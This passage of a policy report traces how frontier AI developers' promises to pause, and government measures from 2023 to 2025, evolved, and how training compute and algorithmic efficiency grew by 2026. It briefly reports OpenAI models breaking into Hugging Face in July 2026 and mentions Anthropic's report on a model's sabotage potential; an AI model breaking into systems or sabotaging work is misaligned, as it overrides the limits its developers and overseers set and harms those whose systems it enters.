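OpenAI described pausing as a "last resort". The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations but cannot block the decision. OpenAI's framework also provides for outside audits of the test results, as often as the advisory group decides.

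Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's, according to Anthropic (2026). Google was also among the 16 companies that agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. The list of companies in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes every company that had been within reach of GPT-4's scale in early 2023 except Nvidia. It also includes Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

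Each company promised to define when a severe risk would become intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. This was the broadest promise to stop that frontier developers had made, and it included no exception based on what rivals did. The promise was voluntary, and although the companies were to consult governments and others on the thresholds, each wrote its own framework.

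In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the original 16 seem not to have written one.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their policies as their models improved. The table shows what each company promised and how much rivals' conduct could change that promise.

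| Policy | Promise to stop | What rivals' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if the next level's safeguards are missing | Looser rules in an extreme emergency only |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No further development of a model that scores critical with safeguards | No exception |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Same promise, with less specific tests | Weaker safeguards if a rival passes a danger level, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
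| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Adjusted requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general promise | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |

Until 2026, Anthropic left its promise unchanged but loosened the conditions around it. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But in October 2024 the company had replaced the fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from danger, dropped the sixfold margin, and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It explained that specific tests went out of date and that nobody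 could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. It also admitted some small breaches in the first year, including tests that were three days late and one set that was not designed around the margin.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before building models at the one below. In May 2025 it activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time and decided that level 3 security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a released model's safeguards, and much less from theft by employees. That is plausible, but the company eased the requirement just as it began to apply.

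The largest revision also came as Anthropic's models approached a danger level. The old policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control if a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that point, but wrote that it was getting harder to be sure (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced this level with a much higher one and dropped the general promise to pause.

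In the policy itself, Anthropic said its main reason for the change was the danger of stopping alone. It argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that a careful developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely, so it was abandoning the promise before having had to keep it.

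The company gave further reasons in the announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Governments had been slower to act than the company had hoped. No single company could put in place some of the safeguards that higher levels might require. The research institute RAND had judged its own top security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

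An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

### What is left of the promises

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains two promises to delay, which apply only to models that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay its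 model until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case the pause letter warned about. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The race would not end even if every developer copied the second promise, because no developer would have to be careful until all the others were. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so even these promises depend on a kind of verification that does not exist yet.

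OpenAI's promise remains more intact. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is blunter than the 2023 wording. The framework no longer tracks persuasion, and it treats an AI system's ability to speed up AI research as a separate category. Under a new proviso, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This drew criticism when Fortune (2025) covered the update. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the proviso as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it applies only if overall risk does not increase.

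OpenAI could meet that condition with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have required, because if a rival's model already lets anyone mount a given attack, a second model with the same ability may add little to the total risk. Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning in 2023 but has allowed itself to use it since 2026, provided that it publishes its analysis and gets its board's approval whenever the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

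### Whether such promises are more credible than a fixed pause

A fixed pause requires companies to stop work now because of a danger that many of them expect later. A conditional pause disrupts little at first, so a board can agree to it. If a pause later becomes necessary, the company should have test results with which to persuade investors and staff. The trigger is also much better defined than "more powerful than GPT-4". And a company that wants to avoid a pause has a reason to get its safeguards ready early. Anthropic says its policy had this effect. To meet its level 3 standard, it developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers, at a cost it found reasonable.

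The best evidence for this view came in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in an unreleased model (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*) and paused some of its development for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause over safety and linked it to the framework's promise. The 2023 letter led to nothing comparable. Still, a two-week pause is too short to show that a company would keep such a promise if that meant falling behind competitors.

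A promise to pause under certain conditions requires little of a company at first, which also makes it hard to rely on. The company would have to pause when its model is most valuable and rivals may be close behind, and it can rewrite the terms before then. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. Most of those revisions were minor and several added outside scrutiny, but no one outside the company could have stopped the one that removed the promise.

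A second weakness is that development continues unless a test shows danger, whereas the pause letter would have made it wait for confidence in safety. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic found in biology. The company responded cautiously by applying its level 3 safeguards, but this approach works only while the necessary safeguards exist.

Because the company runs the tests itself, it also has a reason not to find anything that would oblige it to stop. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic used this point to justify the rewrite. Outsiders can disagree with a company's verdict but can't overrule it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts said the models had apparently already reached the critical level (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026)). OpenAI's own finding came in August and concerned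 a different model.

People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise it. He conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself not to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself, and had urged him to hold it to that. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises worthless.

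The 2023 text supports the critics more than Karnofsky's defence suggests. Anthropic did reserve the right to change the policy, but it said it expected most changes to be incremental, and it limited the exception for others' conduct to an extreme emergency. A reader in 2023 had no reason to expect that ordinary competition would be enough to end the promise. Readers who got as far as the broader exception of October 2024 did have notice.

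Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than leaving in place one the company would not honour. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. But they also saw a loss, because a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. Reporting high risk and announcing a release anyway will not have the same effect.

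Anthropic now recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, preferably through national regulations harmonised across countries. Altman asked Congress for something similar in May 2023, before any of the companies had promised to pause on its own.

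## How governments responded from 2023 to 2025

The pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop, but no government did. By the end of 2025 the United States, the European Union, California and China had all adopted measures on advanced AI, but these mostly covered what developers had to report or do before releasing a model. Only the American controls on chip exports limited anyone's compute, and China was the only country near the frontier subject to them.

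On 30 March 2023 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British government would seek a six-month pause through the United Nations Security Council. In its reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the government favoured a "collaborative approach" with other countries and did not offer a pause. It also pointed out that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government", which gave ministers an easy reason to decline.

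### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Two days after the letter became public, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. The Garante's president issued the order alone as a matter of urgency. In response, OpenAI blocked Italian users.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT on privacy grounds, though the timing suggests a link with the pause letter. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, attribute the inquiry to press coverage of ChatGPT and a recent data breach. The Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had given inaccurate information about them, had not checked users' ages, and had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training.

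The last finding could in principle have threatened training, since a developer with no right to use its data can't lawfully train on them. But the remedy was much milder: on 11 April, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object, and add an age gate. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, but could cite its "legitimate interest" instead. ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, according to *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023).

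None of the conditions required OpenAI to stop or shrink a training run, and the order covered only people in Italy. Still, the Garante used powers it already had to get a leading developer to withdraw its main product from Italy almost at once. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reported that a Rome court later annulled the fine because it found that Italy had no jurisdiction.

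### The White House's voluntary commitments

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. They discussed transparency, security and ways of testing models, according to the White House readout (2023), which does not mention the letter or a pause. The meeting was probably the best opportunity anyone had to arrange a pause. The limit in the letter would have affected mainly OpenAI and Google, both attended, and the government could have assured each that it was watching the other.

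In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. The Future of Life Institute had wanted companies to stop training models above almost the same threshold. The White House instead wanted companies to have insiders and outside experts test the models before major releases, protect the weights from theft, and publish reports on what the models could do.

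The companies also promised to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, although the letter had asked them not to build such systems. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the commitments covered only models more capable than GPT-4, so companies could keep releasing other models as before.

Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Nvidia was one of them, so every company that had been within reach of GPT-4's scale had now signed. The commitments could not have stopped a training run, because their main duties applied to releasing a model, and they set no penalty for violations.

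### The executive order and its reporting threshold

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

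The order required companies to report training under way or planned, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40 per cent of its maximum, would take about 29 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

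The reporting section required something close to the tracking of computing power that the pause letter had requested, but it gave officials no power to refuse permission for a training run or interrupt one.

The threshold was also so high that it had little immediate effect. Grok-3, the first model known to have exceeded it, came out four weeks after the order's repeal, although its training must have started while the order was in force. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

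### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, along with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The participants resolved to study the risks together and to develop their own policies. The declaration was not binding and set no limit on training.

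At the summit, the session on losing control of AI, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, considered greater restrictions on, and "potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development", according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The participants thought the value of such measures would depend on whether governments could keep "bad actors" from evading them. Britain published these notes as the summit's chair and said they were not its own policy.

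Some of the governments and companies at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to state-led testing of the next models before release. China did not join the agreement. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists stronger ideas that participants put off to later summits. One was to presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe to deploy. Another was for governments to start testing early in a training run, which would at least have let an outsider raise the alarm before the run ended. At the next summit, in Seoul, companies made voluntary promises on severe risks.

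The British government later told a committee of the UK Parliament that it had not legislated because a law takes about a year on average and the next models were due within six months. But Parliament can legislate faster when ministers consider a matter urgent, as it did in March 2020 by passing the Coronavirus Act in six days. The government's explanation is also a fair argument for a pause, which would give legislators more time to write rules before the next models arrive.

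### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about half the estimated number for GPT-4. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model during training. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

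These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run and exempts research and development before a model's release. A developer might hesitate to spend billions on a model it could not sell in Europe, but it could still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

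The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to a conditional pause. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Each company makes this judgment itself, as it does under its own safety policy, but under the code a regulator can question its reasoning.

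### California's two bills

California had more direct authority over the developers because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that in its final form covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely, even during training. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of similar disasters costing at least $500 million.

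SB 1047 came closer than any other measure passed by American or European legislators in these years to giving a government power over training. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and a means of shutdown before starting a large training run. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations and sought an injunction, so a court might have ordered a developer to stop. But a developer that met the conditions could have trained a model of any size.

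OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, consistent with Altman's request to Congress for a licensing agency. But Congress had passed no such rules by the summer of 2024, so in practice OpenAI was favoring no law over a state law.

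California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His objection was a reason to cover more models, but SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

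SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require anyone to be able to shut a model down, and it gives the state no power to decide whether a training run may start.

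It does, however, give some legal force to companies' own promises. A large developer that breaks its published plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so ignoring a promise to pause would be unlawful if the plan included one. But the company can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also very small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

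### The turn towards competition

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he signed an order calling for a national AI action plan and a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The repeal ended the government's right to be told about large training runs in advance, though Biden's order had given it no power to stop them.

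Rivalry with other countries had shaped American policy before Trump returned to office. In his last week as president, Biden signed an order to build AI data centres faster. The order (Federal Register, 2025) stated that the government must keep the country "competitive in the global economy". Biden's administration had tried to combine that aim with oversight of the largest models, but Trump's administration dropped much of the oversight.

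Other governments moved in the same direction. The organisers of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Participants at Bletchley had agreed to take up the stronger ideas again in Korea and France, but those ideas did not become binding commitments at either summit.

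Trump's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed in July 2025. It contained more than 90 measures, many of them to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and sell American AI abroad. It also included government tests of frontier models for national security risks and research into how models work and how to control them, but no limit on training.

Congress came closer to pausing state regulation of AI than to pausing AI development. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have blocked measures like California's SB 53. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill in July 2025.

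### Export controls on chips

The export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 were legally binding, unlike the other measures. Companies needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and the government could prosecute those that sold without one. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover those chips, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, largely to prevent resale to China. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

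Biden's final rule, in January 2025, would have gone much further, capping the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy and restricting the export of the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump's administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. The administration also began to bargain over the limits on China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and by August it was allowing them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share.

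Even at their strictest, the US export controls on chips did not limit the size of training runs. American developers faced no limit, and although the controls made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, a Chinese developer with enough chips could lawfully train a model of any size. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, one of the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China.

The chip controls could in theory have made it easier for the United States to pause by lengthening its lead over China, but the United States used that lead to continue development. The controls also made it harder to propose a joint limit to China, which had reason to suspect that the United States wanted to hold it back further.

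### China's rules and public position

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company offering a chatbot to the public had to use lawfully obtained training data and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company also had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The rules did not cover research and development unless the company offered the resulting service to the public in China, so they gave the authorities control over releases but no power to stop a training run.

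Abroad, China presented itself as a supporter of international regulation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI, risk-based testing and a role for the United Nations. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", an evident reference to the American chip controls. At Bletchley two weeks later, the vice-minister Wu Zhaohui said China was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

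In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued a safety framework that listed loss of control over AI among the risks. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A month later, the Chinese government set out to spread AI through most of the country's economy.

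From 2023 to 2025, China did not publicly propose a pause on training, and no government is known to have asked it to join one. American predictions about whether China would agree to a pause were therefore guesses.

### What the letter caused

Most of these measures were under way before the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the chip controls dated from October 2022, and the data breach that helped prompt Italy's inquiry occurred on 20 March 2023, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026). China published its draft rules two weeks after the letter, but they followed earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) gave the British technology ministry's response to the letter, citing a policy paper of 29 March and a task force that ministers had already announced. He called part of this work "aligned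 with" the letter's demands, which does not mean that the letter prompted it.

The letter's influence is clearest in the European Union. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published their own open letter. They cited the institute's letter and rejected some of its more alarmist statements, but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised to write rules for such models into the Act and asked Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a world summit. The institute's letter deserves only part of the credit, because EU member states had already agreed in December 2022 that the Act should deal with general-purpose AI.

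Britain held a summit in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced it in June, a week after the extinction-risk statement and after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the letter's influence on that decision is hard to separate from the influence of the statement and the meeting. There is less evidence of the letter's influence in Washington. The White House's July commitments applied above almost the same capability level as the pause the institute wanted, but GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market, and officials trying to separate existing systems from future ones would probably have chosen it as the threshold anyway.

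## How training scale and investment grew after the letter

No law adopted by the end of 2025 capped the size of a training run, so American developers could train models as large as they could afford. The largest known run since the pause letter used about 24 times the compute estimated for GPT-4. Better methods probably improved models more than the extra compute did, by getting more out of each operation. A cap on compute, the nearest workable version of what the letter asked for, would limit the number of operations but not improvements in methods.

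### The largest known runs

The table lists the largest training run with a published estimate for each year, based on the model's release date. The estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Year | Model | Developer | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 x 10^24 | 0.12 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 x 10^25 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B | OpenAI; Meta | 3.8 x 10^25 | 1.8 |
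| 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5 x 10^26 | 24 |
| 2026 | None known above Grok 4 | | | |

Most of the growth in training compute came in one jump. No model released in 2024 with a known compute figure matched Gemini Ultra. Then in February 2025 xAI, which Elon Musk had founded shortly before the pause letter, released Grok-3, trained with nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra. Grok 4 followed in July with slightly more. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

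The general trend is steeper than this record suggests. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold. Developers achieve this by using more chips at once, buying better chips and running them for longer. The cost of a frontier run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives growth of slightly more than fivefold a year, which is consistent with the compute estimate.

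Longer training runs can't add much more to the growth in compute. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year and accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first with a better model. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027.

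### What constant growth would have produced

From March 2023 to December 2026 is 3.7 years. If the largest training run had grown fourfold every year, as an older estimate of the trend suggested, it would now be about 170 times (4^3.7) the size of GPT-4's. It would be about 390 times the size at the current estimate of fivefold growth, and about 760 times at sixfold. Fivefold growth implies a run of 8 x 10^27 operations, 16 times the size of Grok 4's.

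Nobody outside the companies knows of such a run. One possible reason is that the projection starts from GPT-4, which was far ahead of every other model when it appeared. Epoch AI fits its trend to the five largest models at a time, so a line that starts from GPT-4 runs too high. Another is that a much larger run may have gone unreported, since several leading developers do not publish their training compute.

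Until recently, data centres were also too small to complete a training run of 8 x 10^27 operations in a reasonable time. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, and has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If all its chips worked together at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would need about five months for such a run. The largest data centre Epoch AI knew of in September was less than half that size and would have needed about 11 months. At that speed, Colossus 2 could repeat GPT-4's three-month training run in about ten hours.

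Developers may also have found better uses for their chips than a single enormous run. The evidence from Anthropic, discussed below, points that way.

### How many developers passed GPT-4

Epoch AI's list of models, which runs to about mid-2025, identifies 33 that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They came from 12 organisations in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, up from one organisation when the letter appeared.

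Fourteen of the 33 models have an estimate above GPT-4's. Their developers are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, ByteDance and Zhipu. Eight more models have no estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of those surely rank above GPT-4 too.

The count depends heavily on how Epoch AI estimated each model's compute. Where a developer had published a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, as with Llama 3.1, Epoch AI could calculate the compute almost directly. For Grok-2, it used the hardware and the length of the training run. For models such as GPT-4o, it had to estimate compute from test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knew, and used that curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. It then took the median of the estimates from all the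 tests.

These score-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the error varies widely between models. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 x 10^25 operations, when the true figure was 3.8 x 10^25. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was too high by a factor of almost five. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate, 2.2 x 10^25, is higher than GPT-4's, but the difference is smaller than the average error. Six of the 14 models exceed GPT-4's estimate by more than a factor of 2.2. They come from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, all American companies. Meta was still training one of the six at the time.

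By mid-2025, about as many companies had passed GPT-4's training scale as had been within reach of it in 2023, and two of them were Chinese.

### What better methods added

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or better methods. These methods include improving the structure of the network, choosing the training data more carefully, and finding better ways to teach a model after its first stage of training. Researchers measure the effect of these methods by how much less compute a developer needs, a year later, to reach the same capability.

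In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that better software was reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six a year, in work summarised in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first placed many models and tests on a single scale of capability, to compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used data on training compute to distinguish the gains due to better software from those due to more compute.

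A sixfold yearly saving in compute compounds to about 760-fold over 3.7 years. A run of GPT-4's size in December 2026 would then be as effective as a run about 760 times larger in March 2023. Matching the original GPT-4 would now take about 3 x 10^22 operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A single server with eight H100 chips could do that in a little over three months.

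That last figure assumes a constant rate over a range in which nobody has tested it. Some improvements work only in large models, and a model small enough for one server may not be able to hold all the information GPT-4 contained. Some of the measured saving also comes from training small models on the output of large ones, which is possible only if someone has already trained the large ones. But the conclusion does not depend on the full multiple of 760. Even if the true saving was only threefold a year, the multiple would be almost 60, more than twice the growth in the largest known run.

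### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that this figure includes the later stages of training. Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. This was unusually direct support for the view that methods matter more than scale.

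So models among the world's best in 2026 took less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute, and many took considerably less. Epoch AI's guess for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was 1.5 x 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan's figure does not cover that model, but it suggests the guess is high.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, having used more. Nesov guessed 3 x 10^26 for the first Fable model. Outsiders cannot check any of these numbers, including Kaplan's. Kaplan was also using Anthropic's figures to argue against a rival's proposal for how to limit training.

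Kaplan's other evidence is easier to assess, because half of it concerns OpenAI's models. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems by trial and error. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores 137, lower than o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

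In 2023, developers usually made a much better model by making pretraining, the first stage of training, much larger. OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points with almost no change in that stage. The reinforcement learning behind the gain also takes compute, possibly a lot, and a limit on pretraining alone would not cover it.

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company can need ever more computing power even while the training runs for its finished models stay below 10^26 operations.

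### A cap fixed at GPT-4's compute

If the developers had agreed in March 2023 never to train a model with more than 2.1 x 10^25 operations, and had kept to it, they could not have built Gemini Ultra, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 or Grok 4. The limit would also have ruled out Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute Epoch AI knows fairly precisely, and any 2026 Claude model that came near Kaplan's upper figure. For many other models, the compute estimates are too rough to tell whether they would have exceeded the limit.

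The cap would have allowed DeepSeek's V3, a better model than GPT-4, which was well under the limit. Developers could also have continued to do research, apply reinforcement learning to models of permitted size, build data centres and sell products. As methods improved each year, permitted training runs would have produced more capable models.

The sixfold yearly saving in training compute gives a rough idea of the delay. A run of just under 10^26 operations is 4.8 times the cap, and developers would close that gap in ten or eleven months. Grok 4's training run was 24 times the cap, which would take about 21 months to close. A permanent cap would therefore have held the strongest models back by one to two years if research on methods had continued at the same speed. That research would probably have slowed somewhat, making the delay longer, because large models help developers train small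 ones and profits from large models pay for research.

A year or two is far longer than the six months the letter requested, and safety researchers could have used the time. But a fixed cap would not have kept models at GPT-4's level. To do that, developers would have had to cut the cap to a sixth of its previous level every year, and they would soon have been trying to police training runs small enough for an ordinary server room.

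According to Kaplan, the same arithmetic puts most 2026 Claude models below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's reporting rule and California's SB 53. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower, so it still covers more models.

### How much more capable the models became

AI tests quickly become outdated, which makes it hard to compare 2023 with 2026. MMLU, a set of exam questions, was the standard measure when the letter appeared. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on it, and two years later GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. The test left little room for a larger gain. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93 per cent.

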